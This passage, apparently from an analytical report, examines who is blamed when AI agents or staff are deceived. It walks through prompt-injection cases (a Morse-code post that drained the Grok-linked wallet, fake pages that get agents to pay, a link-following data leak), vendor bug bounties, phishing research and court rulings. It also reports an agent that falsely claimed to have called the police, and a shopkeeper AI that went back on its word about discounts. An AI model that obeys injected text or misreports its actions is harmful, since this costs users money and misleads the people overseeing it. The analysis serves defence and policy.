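On 4 May 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code that led the two bots to send three billion tokens of DRB, a minor cryptocurrency, out of that wallet. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry with an AI-generated summary in a public incident register, values them at $150,000 to $200,000. The range is wide partly because the token's price fluctuates.

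The existing check was easy to satisfy. According to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*, the wallet's transfer tools became available once it held a particular digital collectible, which the attacker sent it as a gift.

Bankr's pseudonymous founder, 0xDeployer, said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that only Grok's X account controlled it. The AI Incident Database, another public register, lists xAI and Bankr as alleged developers of the system, and Bankr as one of its deployers. Portnox blames the payment on the lack of a transaction limit and of anyone who could have stopped it.

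Bankr seems to have had the easiest way to prevent the loss, since it had created the wallet and decided that a post from Grok would count as an order to pay. A chatbot that repeats or decodes strangers' messages in public is mostly harmless until somebody connects a wallet to its posts. xAI could have made Grok less likely to repeat or decode such messages, and perhaps should have, but it could hardly be expected to secure a wallet that another company had set up.

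About 80% of the money came back. Some reports describe part of the rest as an informal reward for finding the flaw, though 0xDeployer said what to do with it was still to be discussed with the token's holders. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out that the recovery depended on people negotiating after the transfer, because no limit had applied before it.

Two weeks later, on 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 wallets. It locked the system and promised to reimburse "any and all lost funds". In MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System*, Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, says the attacker probably exploited the trust between Grok and Bankrbot again. The three addresses that Xian linked to the attacker together held about $440,000. If Xian is right, whatever Bankr changed after the first theft had left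 that trust in place. But Bankr accepted the cost without waiting for anyone to sue, unlike Clorox's contractor and FACC's chief executive.

### A shopkeeper that couldn't say no

In 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs began Project Vend, an experiment in which a version of Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude set prices and dealt with customers through the office chat system. The customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, persuaded it to give them discount codes and a few free items. When one customer questioned the discounts, Claude said it would end them, but it was offering them again within days, and the shop lost money.

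Anthropic suggested that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree, and that it lacked proper business tools and instructions. It did not blame the customers. The later version of the shop had newer models, procedures the shopkeeper had to follow before quoting a price, and a second AI agent as manager. Anthropic said the procedures contributed more to the improvement than the manager did. The manager ran on the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and had some of the same generosity.

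The shop illustrates all three readings of persuadability. Training can presumably make a model less eager to please. The lack of a fixed minimum price was a design fault. But a good shopkeeper sometimes adjusts a price after hearing from a customer, and some customers' stories are true.

### How vendors answered the reports of July 2026

Most public cases of deceived agents come from researchers who attack a product and tell its maker. In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) argues that four pieces of research that appeared within about ten days in July 2026 reveal the same flaw. They concern a forged click in a browser extension, an agent's poisoned memory, a cheap backdoor, and the changing permissions of connectors, the add-ons that link a chatbot to other services. The four are less alike than this argument suggests, because the connector research tracked changes without attacking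 anything, and the forged click didn't involve persuading a model.

Claude for Chrome is an extension that lets Claude act in a user's browser. Manifold Security found that another extension could make it start any of nine built-in tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google document or calendar, because it mistook clicks generated by a program for clicks by the user. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the problem occurred whichever Claude model was running, because the bug was in the extension. Training the model would therefore not fix it, and the error is of the same kind as that of Hardy's confused compiler.

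After a related flaw came to light in April, Anthropic had already restricted outside programs to the nine tasks, instead of letting them give Claude any text they liked. By default, the user also had to approve a task before Claude read anything, but users who had chosen "Act without asking" skipped this step. Anthropic's own experiment with paid testers showed that an approval box is a weak last defence.

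Manifold reported the problem on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day, then closed it as part of the April flaw, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". Manifold found the code unchanged on 7 July, eight releases later, and The Hacker News confirmed this by unpacking the extension. Anthropic had published no response to the findings by 14 July.

The researchers say that one line of code would reject forged clicks. If so, Anthropic had a simple alternative design and knew about the problem for at least seven weeks, which comes close to the definition of a design defect. The attack does require the user to have installed a rogue extension, but the user couldn't have fixed the code.

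Manifold's second report, about a setting in the extension that turned off all permission checks, is harder to judge. Anthropic closed it too, because only the extension could use the setting, and only for tasks the user had already chosen to run unattended. An outsider would have to find another flaw before exploiting the setting. Manifold would still remove it, so that a future mistake elsewhere could not let a forged click lead to theft without the user noticing.

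Anthropic dealt differently with a security hole that the researcher Ayush Paul found in Claude's ordinary chat product. Willison (2026) explains in *How I tricked Claude into leaking your deepest, darkest secrets* that Claude could open only web addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. This restriction stops most attempts to smuggle out private information, but it had an exception for links on pages Claude had already opened. Paul's website claimed that AI assistants had to identify their users, and it got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. OpenAI's Safe Url has a similar weakness in principle.

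Anthropic fixed the vulnerability by removing the exception. Every user got the fix, but Claude can no longer use that tool to follow links from page to page, which might inconvenience honest researchers. The company did not pay Paul a reward, saying it had already found the problem itself. If so, users were exposed to a leak that Anthropic knew about, though it is unclear for how long.

It is harder to blame whoever granted an agent its access when that access can change after approval. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked these add-ons for six weeks and found that one changed every nine minutes on average, or about 6,700 changes in total. Some changes added a new tool or the ability to write as well as read. PromptArmor sells a service that tracks such changes, and many of them may be trivial. But a manager who approved a connector that could only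 read the company's files may later be running one that can also alter them.

PromptArmor's companion study, *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appear to pass requests to a second AI service. Anyone who approves one of these connectors may be relying on the judgement of a model they have never heard of. As with Hardy's compiler, somebody can widen the permissions later, and here the customer may not know about it.

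In further demonstrations in August, the security company Zenity showed that a malicious email could make Claude's browser agent share a user's Google Drive with an attacker, and that a calendar invitation could make Perplexity's Comet browser attack its user's password manager, according to CTech. Zenity sells protection for agents and had announced $125 million in new funding the same week. This helps explain why the demonstrations were so public, but it is no reason to doubt them.

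### Bait for agents with money

Criminals have started to write web pages that target AI agents able to make payments. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two such campaigns found by the security company Zscaler. One site posed as documentation for programming software. Its hidden text told coding agents that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and the money went to the attacker. The same site also tried to cheat human programmers. The other site posed as DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency, and told agents to treat it as the authoritative DeBank site.

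Zscaler tested both sites on its own agent, running it with 26 language models in turn. Four of the models, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the fraudulent payment. Two others, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the fake DeBank site to be genuine when they had nothing to compare it with. When the agent had the real site as a reference, none of the models made that mistake.

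That second result confirms, in a small, practical way, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that an agent's resistance depends on what it can verify. The remedy was information that a deployer could supply as easily as a provider. The first result points more to the choice of model, since 22 of the 26 kept the money.

Nobody outside the tests is known to have paid, and there has been no public argument about who was at fault. Fault would be hard to assign. A limit of £50 per transaction would let every $3 payment through, and an employer might not notice one for months. A list of approved sellers would work better, but it would also stop an agent from buying a cheap tool that its user needs.

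Coding agents inside large companies follow documentation written by strangers. Schneier's *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* reports a test in which researchers set up software that would signal them if anyone installed it. The first signal from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more came later from other large companies and startups. The agents involved included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes. None of the three makers had commented when the story appeared.

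Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, wrote in an interview that agents don't question vendors' documents "and neither do the humans supervising them". His remark blames both the agent and its supervisor. It also suggests that a programmer without an agent might have installed the same thing, though more slowly.

### Where the blame settled

| Case | Deceived party | Who took the public blame | What followed |
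|---|---|---|---|
| Hewlett-Packard | Telephone companies' clerks | The chair who started the inquiry, and the investigators | Resignation, settlement, new laws |
| FACC | An employee | The employee, her boss, the finance chief and the chief executive | Dismissals and a failed lawsuit |
| Clorox | The contractor's help desk | The contractor, which blames Clorox | A lawsuit that is still going |
| Grok's wallet | Grok and Bankrbot | Mainly Bankr, for the missing limits | Most of the money returned, then a second theft |
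| Project Vend | Claude as shopkeeper | Anthropic, by its own account | New procedures and newer models |
| Claude for Chrome | The browser extension | Anthropic | No complete fix by mid-July 2026 |
| Claude's web tool | Claude | Anthropic | The risky ability removed |

In the staff cases, most of the visible consequences fell on people and companies, through dismissals, resignations and lawsuits. FACC, for example, dismissed its chief executive four months after the fraud was announced. The visible consequences of the agent cases were mostly changes to software, partly because nobody can dismiss Claude for giving away a discount. Attention therefore goes straight to the companies that built and connected the agent.

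Agents have an advantage over employees in that one fix can protect every user. Removing Claude's ability to follow certain links protected everyone who used it, whereas dismissing the FACC employee removed one person who had just learned from an expensive mistake. But customers depend on the vendor to fix the software and can't force it to. An employer that dislikes its staff's password habits can issue security keys immediately, while a company that dislikes how Claude for Chrome handles clicks can only switch it off or wait for the vendor to change it.

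Users who granted access have mostly escaped blame so far, at least in public, but they are still expected to follow security advice. The quickest protection against the forged click, for instance, was to turn off "Act without asking" and review every other extension in the browser. That was sensible while the flaw remained. It would be unfair if a company later used the advice to blame a user for a loss, since few people read security news about their browser extensions.

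It's hard to tell how typical these incidents are. FACC announced its loss publicly and Clorox reported its disruption to federal regulators, but a small firm that pays a false invoice may tell only its bank. Flaws in agents can also go unannounced. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how a researcher named Guan reported a serious flaw to Anthropic in October 2025. The company raised its severity rating from 9.3 to 9.4, apparently out of 10, and paid a $100 reward. It added to a page of security advice in its documentation but didn't issue a public warning or an entry in the standard catalogue of software flaws. GitHub at first dismissed a related report about its Copilot agent as a known issue.

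A deployer that searched the public record before buying would not have found that flaw in the usual place, so it is harder to argue that the deployer should have known about it. The record also overrepresents striking demonstrations, because security companies have a strong incentive to publish them. Among these agent cases, only the two at Bankr involved a known theft by an outsider. Researchers staged most of the others, so they show what agents can be manipulated into doing and how vendors react, but very little about how often anyone loses money.

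## Surveys and published policies on who is to blame

Publicised incidents are too few and too unusual to show how organisations normally assign blame. Surveys of employers and the public cover more ordinary cases, and AI companies publish rules on which failures they will pay people to report. However, an organisation's conduct may differ from its written policy.

### Passwords on sticky notes

Security specialists in the 1990s often blamed bad passwords on careless staff. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 responses to an online questionnaire, about half from employees of a technology company and the rest from people in organisations around the world. They then interviewed 30 people at the technology company and a construction firm.

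Half of the respondents admitted writing their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank. Many blamed the security rules, which had led people to handle passwords less safely. One said he had to write his password down because he was "forced into changing it every month". Others chose very simple passwords or added a new number to the same name each time.

The two organisations Adams and Sasse studied had stopped issuing computer-generated passwords and let staff choose their own, but rarely explained what made a good one. One employee thought his wife's maiden name would be a safe password because a stranger was unlikely to guess it. The security departments considered staff "inherently insecure" and so told them as little as possible. When staff then made mistakes, the departments took this as confirmation and made the rules stricter. Adams and Sasse concluded that security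 depends mainly on its designers, who should treat staff as partners.

This evidence is self-reported, and someone who writes down passwords has a motive to blame the rules. The construction firm offers some independent support, since its staff could see the threats around them and looked after their own passwords very well.

The study was about breaking rules, but its argument also applies to deception when an employer's own practices resemble an attacker's. If a company's IT staff regularly ask employees for their passwords, employees can't easily tell when a caller who asks for one is a fraudster.

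Adams and Sasse also found a problem with using computer records to decide who is at fault. The technology company required individual passwords partly so that its logs would show who had done what. Only one interviewee had thought about this, and he sometimes logged in with a colleague's password so that the colleague would "get it in the neck" if anything went wrong. An AI agent that works under its user's login can cause the same confusion by accident, because the log may name the user as the sender of an email that the agent sent.

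### What happens to staff who click

Many employers still hold staff responsible. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, surveyed people who run security awareness programmes and found that 88% of their organisations measured how many staff clicked on simulated phishing emails, and 42% had issued disciplinary warnings for security breaches. The table shows how these organisations responded to security mistakes of all kinds, not just phishing.

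| Response | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Told the person's line manager | 63% |
| Made the person retake online training | 51% |
| Arranged a meeting with a security specialist | 49% |
| Took disciplinary action | 42% |
| Reduced the person's privileged access | 32% |
| Locked the computer until the person finished training | 17% |
| Named and shamed the person | 15% |

More than 90% used some kind of sanction, according to CREST's summary of the research. Many also used rewards, and 63% gave public recognition.

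The NCSC gives several reasons for not punishing staff who click on phishing emails. Nobody can spot every one, and anyone who examined each message closely would have no time left for work. Punishing staff for falling for their employer's own fake email therefore "starts to resemble entrapment" and could create legal risk. People also click because they are busy or stressed, and threats don't change that. Staff who fear for their jobs will also keep quiet about mistakes. The NCSC suggests counting how many people report an email as well as how many click, because staff will report less if their employer seems to prefer no reports.

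CREST's researchers tested punishment in a laboratory. Participants who fell for a phishing email got a brief training message, had to take a compulsory course, or lost some of their pay. All three made people less likely to fall for phishing than a control group. But participants thought the course and the lost pay were relatively unfair, and both made them more anxious. The course also interfered with their work. CREST recommends the brief message, though the large field trials found that such lessons do little in a real workplace.

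The laboratory result and the Swiss company trial both weaken the NCSC's claim that threats don't work. In the Swiss trial, an email threatening compulsory training reduced later failures. The NCSC's point about reporting is stronger. CREST's experiment measured detection, work and mood, but not whether people who had clicked would admit it.

Organisations in the survey usually responded more severely when the same person kept clicking. There is a reasonable case for this, because staff gain little personally from being careful, as Herley's argument implies, and a sanction gives them a reason to be. But a fixed limit on mistakes would penalise many people who were just unlucky, since chance alone could explain much of the repeated clicking at UC San Diego Health.

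Reducing a repeat clicker's access is easier to justify than a disciplinary warning, because it limits the damage even if the person learns nothing. It can still feel like a punishment, especially to a payments clerk who is no longer allowed to make payments.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in complex automated systems and their press coverage. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to the failure absorbs the blame and so protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The examples in Memex's *Moral crumple zones* include the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France aircraft, and the safety driver in an Uber car. Elish argues that people may wrongly hold responsible someone who had only limited control over what the machine did. These are selected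 cases, so they show that this can happen but not how often.

With an AI agent, the nearest human is usually the user who approved an action or switched off the approval requests. No one was that closely involved with the human-resources email, because Deep Research read it and sent the data on its own. But an employer could still blame the employee who had connected the mailbox.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that the agent will be blamed. If regulators say that agents decide or understand, accountability may fall on "a non-existent subject". The paper proposes placing all responsibility on the people who configure the agent, and relying on system records instead of the agent's explanations of what it did. Relying on records seems right, because one agent in He and colleagues' tests wrote that it had called the police when it had called nobody.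 But the people who configure an agent may work for the deployer, and may have had no influence over the training that left the model easy to deceive.

Experiments suggest that most people don't blame the AI much. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors divided the fault for several harms involving AI. They gave the AI system some of it in 97 of 389 responses (24.9%). That share was higher in two cases where the researchers had made the deployer contribute to the harm, one about a leaked manuscript (39.6%) and one about lost data (37.1%). One participant gave the AI 20% of the fault for repeating confidential information, but no more, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it".

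The researchers then stopped participants from assigning fault to the AI. Suppose a juror had given the AI 20%, the deployer 60% and the user 20% (these numbers are invented). Dividing the AI's 20% proportionally between the other two would leave the deployer with 75% and the user with 25%. In the experiment, more blame shifted to the victim or the user than a proportional split would produce. A rule that software cannot be at fault could therefore unintentionally leave people harmed by software with more of the blame.

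Blame also depends on which parties an account mentions. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants blamed the human user less when the chain of events included a developer, while their view of the AI hardly changed. They judged the developer about the same whether it had ignored its safety evaluations for profit or never carried any out. An incident report that names only the user and the agent may therefore help to create a moral crumple zone, in which the user takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

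None of this shows how the public would divide blame between a provider and a deployer. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), for instance, had participants rank the user, the AI system and "the AI system's developer or deployer" by responsibility. Grouping developers with deployers hides the disagreement that matters most when a company connects someone else's agent to its own mailboxes.

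### What AI companies will pay to hear about

In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders who report security flaws in its products. The rules are evidence about blame because a company that pays for a report is treating the flaw as its own problem. A rule that excludes a type of flaw is harder to interpret, because the company may think the flaw is someone else's fault, that it can't be fixed, or that reports of it would be too hard to judge.

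Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors. Of these vendors, 36% had no channel for reporting flaws, and only 18% mentioned flaws specific to AI. Of the 14 vendors that took a position on prompt injection, 10 accepted it as a flaw, compared with 3 of 11 for jailbreaking. Vendors almost always accepted flaws defined by their consequences, such as access to another customer's data.

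In Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026), researchers who reported flaws to AI vendors write that the vendors "almost universally" answered, "It's not our problem." The vendors accepted responsibility for the security of the model itself but put prompt injection and user error outside their programmes. This is one group's experience. The researchers propose that the industry agree on who must fix what.

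The rules of four large companies show more exactly what each treats as a flaw in the agent. OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March. Google launched its AI programme in October 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Microsoft last revised its *Copilot Bounty Program* in October 2026. Anthropic's rules date from May 2026.

| Company | What it accepts | What it excludes |
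|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Outside text that hijacks a user's agent at least half the time and causes a harmful action or a leak | Jailbreaks |
| Google | Injections that cause harmful actions or leak private data | Jailbreaks, and injections that affect only content |
| Microsoft | Injections that expose another user's data or act on that user's behalf | Injections that affect only the attacker, and flaws that depend on the user's settings or unlikely actions |
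| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code, with no mention of prompt injection | Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations |

News reports seem to conflict on whether Google's AI bug bounty program covers prompt injections. Infosecurity Magazine and SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that they were out of scope. Yet OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples that qualify, an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and one that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker. Google evidently pays for reports of injections that do harm, but not of those that only get a model to say something odd.

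All four companies exclude jailbreaks. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, and that it is hard to tell whether two researchers have reported the same one. The first reason fits the distinction between a user who misuses an agent and an outsider who turns it against its user.

Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* come close to describing persuadability as impossible to eliminate. They contrast security vulnerabilities, which have a loophole to fix, with abuse risks, which are "often inherent to product features". Google keeps the feature and adds protections that limit large-scale abuse, so a company can regard a weakness as part of its product and still accept a duty to contain it.

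OpenAI now pays bounties for some model security issues. In an earlier policy, which Piao and colleagues quote, it argued that such issues were not "standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly" and so did not suit a bounty. The attack on Deep Research, with its 50% success rate, would just meet the current threshold. The threshold makes reports easier to confirm, but it is a poor guide to how dangerous an attack is. An attack that worked one time in ten would not qualify, although sending it to 1,000 mailboxes would compromise about 100 of them.

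Microsoft pays less for reports of attacks that need the victim to act. It rates an injection that steals another user's data as "Critical" if it needs no action from that user and "Important" if it needs a click or more. For a complete report in the category that includes prompt injection, the listed awards are $8,000 for Critical and $4,000 for Important. Halving the award makes sense because an attack that needs the victim's help will fail more often, but that doesn't mean a victim who clicks deserves half the blame.

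Anthropic goes furthest in assigning responsibility to users. One mode of Claude Code lets the agent edit any file in its working folder without asking, and other software on the computer may then run those files. Anthropic's rules make this "the responsibility of the user" who switched the mode on. That is fair to a programmer who understands the risk, but someone can agree to unattended edits without realising that an edited file might run as a program.

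Companies don't always act as their policies suggest. Piao and colleagues note that Cursor, which makes a coding agent, had fixed a flaw that let attackers run their own code through prompt injection, even though its policy didn't mention AI flaws. GitHub initially dismissed the report about its Copilot agent, then paid $500 for it, according to The Next Web. Google also paid for a report of a related flaw in Gemini.

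### Does a prompt injection deserve a number?

GitHub and Google did not give their flaws CVE numbers, which identify entries in the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Anthropic did not assign one either when it paid Guan. Security teams use these numbers to find software that needs updating, so a deployer may not learn about a flaw without one.

In August 2026 researchers presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that could start from a single malicious post on GitHub. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Anthropic released several patches and assigned CVE-2026-54316 to a flaw that let a prompt injection run code and steal login details. In that case, at least, Anthropic treated the deception of its agent as an ordinary product flaw.

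Some security researchers think this approach can mislead people. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that blocking one prompt achieves little, because someone will find another, often on the same day. Calling the problem "fixed" then gives users false confidence. The post calls the weakness "a design choice", since an attacker who controls an agent can do whatever the agent could do for its user. mbgsec wants defenders to know how much power each agent has.

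A CVE number makes sense when a patch can cut off a deceived agent's access to a dangerous ability, but less sense for each new wording that deceives a model. Deployers need to know about both kinds of weakness, even though installing an update will only fix the first.

### "Don't click bad links", for agents

OpenAI advises people to give an agent access only to the data it needs, give it specific instructions and check its confirmation requests carefully. It also recommends logged-out mode in Atlas for tasks that don't require the user's accounts, such as holiday research. It says this guidance may not prevent every prompt injection, and alongside the guidance it lists its own protections, including training and monitoring.

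The advice about confirmation requests is much like telling staff not to click on bad links. Both depend on a busy person noticing a deception at the right moment, which most of Anthropic's paid testers failed to do. Logged-out mode is more like a security key, because it protects the user whether or not anyone notices the deception. The user chooses it once, and a deceived agent then has no logged-in account to misuse. Specific instructions help too, but someone who wants a summary of the day's email can't make that request narrow enough to exclude strangers' messages.

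The Decoder's complaint that OpenAI is shifting responsibility onto users therefore applies more to the advice that they catch the agent's mistakes, because this makes them part of the defence. It is reasonable to ask users not to give a holiday planner access to their bank account, provided the product makes that easy.

AI companies can reply that only the user or the deployer can decide what an agent should have access to. In its security documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic writes under the heading "User responsibility" that the agent "only has the permissions you grant it". It also makes users responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them. Whatever legal force the wording has, there is a good argument for this position, because Anthropic can't know whether a folder contains holiday photographs or the company payroll.

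But to decide which permissions to grant, users need information they often lack, such as how often outsiders can deceive the agent. Permissions can also change later, as PromptArmor found with connectors. Anthropic checks connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but says it does not audit the security of the servers behind them. A user who sees a connector in the official directory could easily assume that Anthropic does audit the server's security.

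The provider also chooses the default settings. In Claude Code's auto mode, according to Anthropic's documentation, a second model reviews the agent's actions "instead of you". The clause on user responsibility covers commands that the user is asked to approve, so it is a weak basis for blaming the user for a dangerous command that the second model let through.

The two organisations that Adams and Sasse studied made staff responsible for choosing passwords without teaching them how. An AI provider does something similar if it leaves users to set an agent's permissions without telling them how often the agent is deceived. OpenAI and Anthropic publish some of these figures, but in long system cards that few people will read before connecting a mailbox to an agent. It would be fairer to hold users responsible for their choice if the provider showed them the relevant figure on the screen where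 they grant access.

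## What courts and statutes decided about deceived staff and deceived agents

An AI company can say in its terms that users are responsible for what they let an agent do, but a court may disagree about who should bear the loss. Courts have already ruled on who pays when a fraudster deceives an employee, and legislators have started to write rules for AI.

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. A small joinery firm uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers, and it owes its timber merchant £40,000. A fraudster posing as the merchant emails an invoice for that amount and claims to have changed banks. The agent accepts the invoice as genuine and sends the money to the fraudster's account.

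### Four payments for a boss on holiday

Patricia Reilly was the credit controller at Peebles Media Group, a magazine publisher in Glasgow. She collected money from customers and had no authority to make payments. In October 2015 the managing director, Yvonne Bremner, flew to Tenerife. Reilly's line manager, who could make payments, left for her own holiday a day later. A fraudster began emailing Reilly under Bremner's name and told her to pay companies that Peebles had never dealt with.

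Lord Summers (2019), in *Peebles Media Group Ltd against Patricia Reilly*, describes several moments when someone might have noticed.

| Day | Amount | Who paid it | A missed chance to stop the fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday | £24,800 | The line manager, in about two minutes | Reilly left the real Bremner a voicemail about a payment. Bremner found it that evening and didn't call back |
| Monday | £75,200 | Reilly, with her line manager's login | The bank's website showed a fraud warning, which Reilly clicked past without reading |
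| Tuesday | £56,750 and £36,500 | Reilly, with the same login | The bank's fraud team became suspicious and rang the company, but reached Reilly, who confirmed the payments |

The bank manager who handled the company's account knew that Reilly was using someone else's login. He had discretion to allow this when the authorised people were away, and he released Tuesday's money after Reilly's confirmation. But the fraudster had deceived Reilly, so her confirmation only showed that she still believed the emails.

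The finance director uncovered the fraud on the Thursday. The bank recovered £85,265.98 of the £193,250 paid out. Peebles demoted the line manager and dismissed Reilly, after a disciplinary hearing that Bremner chaired. Peebles then sued Reilly for the other £107,984.02.

### Why Reilly did not have to pay

Employees in Britain owe their employer reasonable skill and care. An employer can in principle sue an employee who falls short, but this hardly ever happens. SCL's *Employees’ Contractual Duties of Care in the Face of Whaling Attacks* (2020) discusses what it calls the first reported British case about what the duty requires of someone who receives a phishing email.

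Peebles relied on clues in the messages, such as a misspelt company name, an amount in dollars, and Bremner's full name at the bottom. Summers thought the company was reading them with hindsight. Reilly believed her boss was typing on a phone from abroad, which would explain some odd wording. When she queried the dollar amount, the fraudster called it a typo.

Reilly's failure to heed the bank's warning was harder to excuse, because it described fraudulent emails from senior staff so closely that, in the judge's words, it "could have been written for this transaction". But Reilly had watched her line manager click past the warning on the Friday, and Summers held that a junior employee could to some extent follow her superior's example. He also doubted that reading it would have helped, because both people she might have asked were on holiday.

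He did find one breach of her duty. Reilly had moved money between two company accounts to cover Tuesday's payments, though neither her employer nor the fraudster had told her to. But Summers held that losing money to a fraudster was not the natural result of such a transfer. He added that if she had asked for permission, she would have emailed the person she took to be Bremner, and the fraudster would have agreed.

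Peebles appealed and lost. Scottish Legal News' *Publishing company defrauded of over £193,000 fail to appeal decision that ex-employee* reports Lord Carloway's reasons, given on behalf of the three appeal judges. He accepted that paying large sums to strangers without an invoice might seem extraordinary, but the company hadn't challenged the finding that Reilly sincerely believed the orders came from her managing director. She was "neither trained nor experienced" in paying creditors, and there was no finding that she knew a payment needed an invoice. The bank knew about this kind of scam and had still released the money, so the judges found it hard to fault her. Carloway also noted that employers can usually insure against such losses, while few employees insure against their own negligence.

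The judgments do not protect every deceived employee. A trained payments clerk who ignored the same warning might well lose, and Summers accepted that an employee could be careless enough to owe damages. By the time Reilly won, she had been unable to earn a living for four years, according to the BBC's *Employee who fell for £200k email scam feared she would lose her home*.

The judges did not blame Peebles for failing to train Reilly either. Summers thought any fraud training should have gone to the people who normally made payments, since nobody could have foreseen that Reilly would be left to make them. SCL disagrees and would give all staff some basic training. Training had small effects in most of the email trials, so the stronger criticism of Peebles is probably that everyone in the department knew where the line manager kept her banking details.

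The joinery firm can't sue its agent, but it could try to sue a bookkeeper who had approved the payment. If the owner always approved the agent's requests without reading them, the bookkeeper could argue, as Reilly did, that a junior employee may follow a superior's example. A bookkeeper who had connected the agent to the bank account without asking anyone would be in a weaker position, because that would resemble Reilly's transfer between accounts. A court might also think the loss less remote, because agents are known to act on false messages.

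### When a bank's security is good enough

In the United States, many disputes about stolen business payments are between a company and its bank. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that states adopt, governs business transfers, while a separate federal law protects consumers. Chief Judge Lynch (2012), in *Patco Constr. Co., Inc. v. People's United Bank*, explains how the Article divides a loss:

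1. The bank normally bears the loss from a payment that its customer did not authorise.
2. The customer bears it if the customer did authorise the payment, or if the law of agency binds the customer to an order that someone else gave.
3. The customer also bears it if the two had agreed on a security procedure, the procedure was "commercially reasonable", and the bank followed it in good faith.
4. Even then, the customer can pass the loss back by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's own people or with information from a source the customer controlled.

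A commercially reasonable procedure need not be the best available, but it must suit the particular customer. The official commentary puts the burden of offering such a procedure on banks because they usually choose the procedures and can best judge how well they work.

Lynch's opinion was one of three that applied these rules to thefts in 2009 and 2010. Judge Duggan wrote the opinion in *Experi-Metal Inc v. Comerica Bank* (2011), and Judge Wollman wrote the one in *Choice Escrow and Land Title, LLC v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2014).

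| | Experi-Metal | Patco | Choice Escrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Maker of metal car parts | Building contractor | Company holding money for house sales |
| Sent to thieves | $1,901,269 | $588,851 | $440,000 |
| Not recovered | $561,399 | $345,444 | $440,000 |
| Was the security procedure reasonable? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Result | The bank bore the loss | The appeal court overturned the bank's earlier win and sent the case back | The customer bore the loss |

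At Experi-Metal, a vice-president forwarded a phishing email to the company's controller, who entered his login details and the code from his security token on a fake website. Over the next six and a half hours, thieves ordered more than 90 transfers, many of them to Russia and Estonia. They funded the transfers by running up a $5 million overdraft on an account that usually held nothing.

Duggan decided the case on the bank's conduct rather than the controller's mistake. He held that the bank's security procedure was reasonable and that the bank had followed it. But the bank also had to prove good faith, which includes meeting reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing, and it offered no adequate evidence of what those standards were. Duggan was inclined to think that a bank dealing fairly would have stopped the transfers sooner. Comerica lost partly because it had the burden of proof,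 and a better-prepared bank might have won on similar facts.

Patco's bank had bought software that gave each transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. Patco's ordinary payments scored between 10 and 214, while the fraudulent payments whose scores appear in the judgment scored between 563 and 790. Nobody at the bank looked at the scores. A high score only triggered the customer's security questions, and the bank had already set the system to ask them for every payment above $1. Software that secretly records typing could therefore capture the answers during any routine payment. Lynch held that these failures together made the procedure unreasonable. The parties still disagreed about how the thieves had got the answers, and the court left open what duties Patco might have had.

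BancorpSouth had offered Choice Escrow "dual control", under which one employee enters a payment and another approves it. Choice declined and signed a waiver. In November 2009, after a warning about phishing, Choice asked whether the bank could limit foreign transfers. The bank recommended dual control again, and a manager at Choice replied that one employee was often in the office alone. Four months later, after another employee fell for a phishing attack, thieves used her login to send $440,000 abroad.

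Wollman found the manager's excuse weak. The employee who was often alone had no authority to make transfers, and the second approval could have waited until the afternoon. The payment's note, "invoice:equipment", was odd for a company that handles house sales, but the court did not expect a bank with 400,000 accounts to notice. Choice had knowingly taken a riskier option because it was more convenient.

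### When the customer's own agent gives the order

In all three American cases, thieves sent the orders with stolen logins. In the joinery example, the firm's own agent sends the order with a login the firm gave it for paying suppliers. An American bank would argue that the firm had authorised the payment, and it would probably be right, because the agent's false belief about who owned the account doesn't change who gave the order. The firm would then bear the loss, and a court might never consider whether the bank's security was reasonable.

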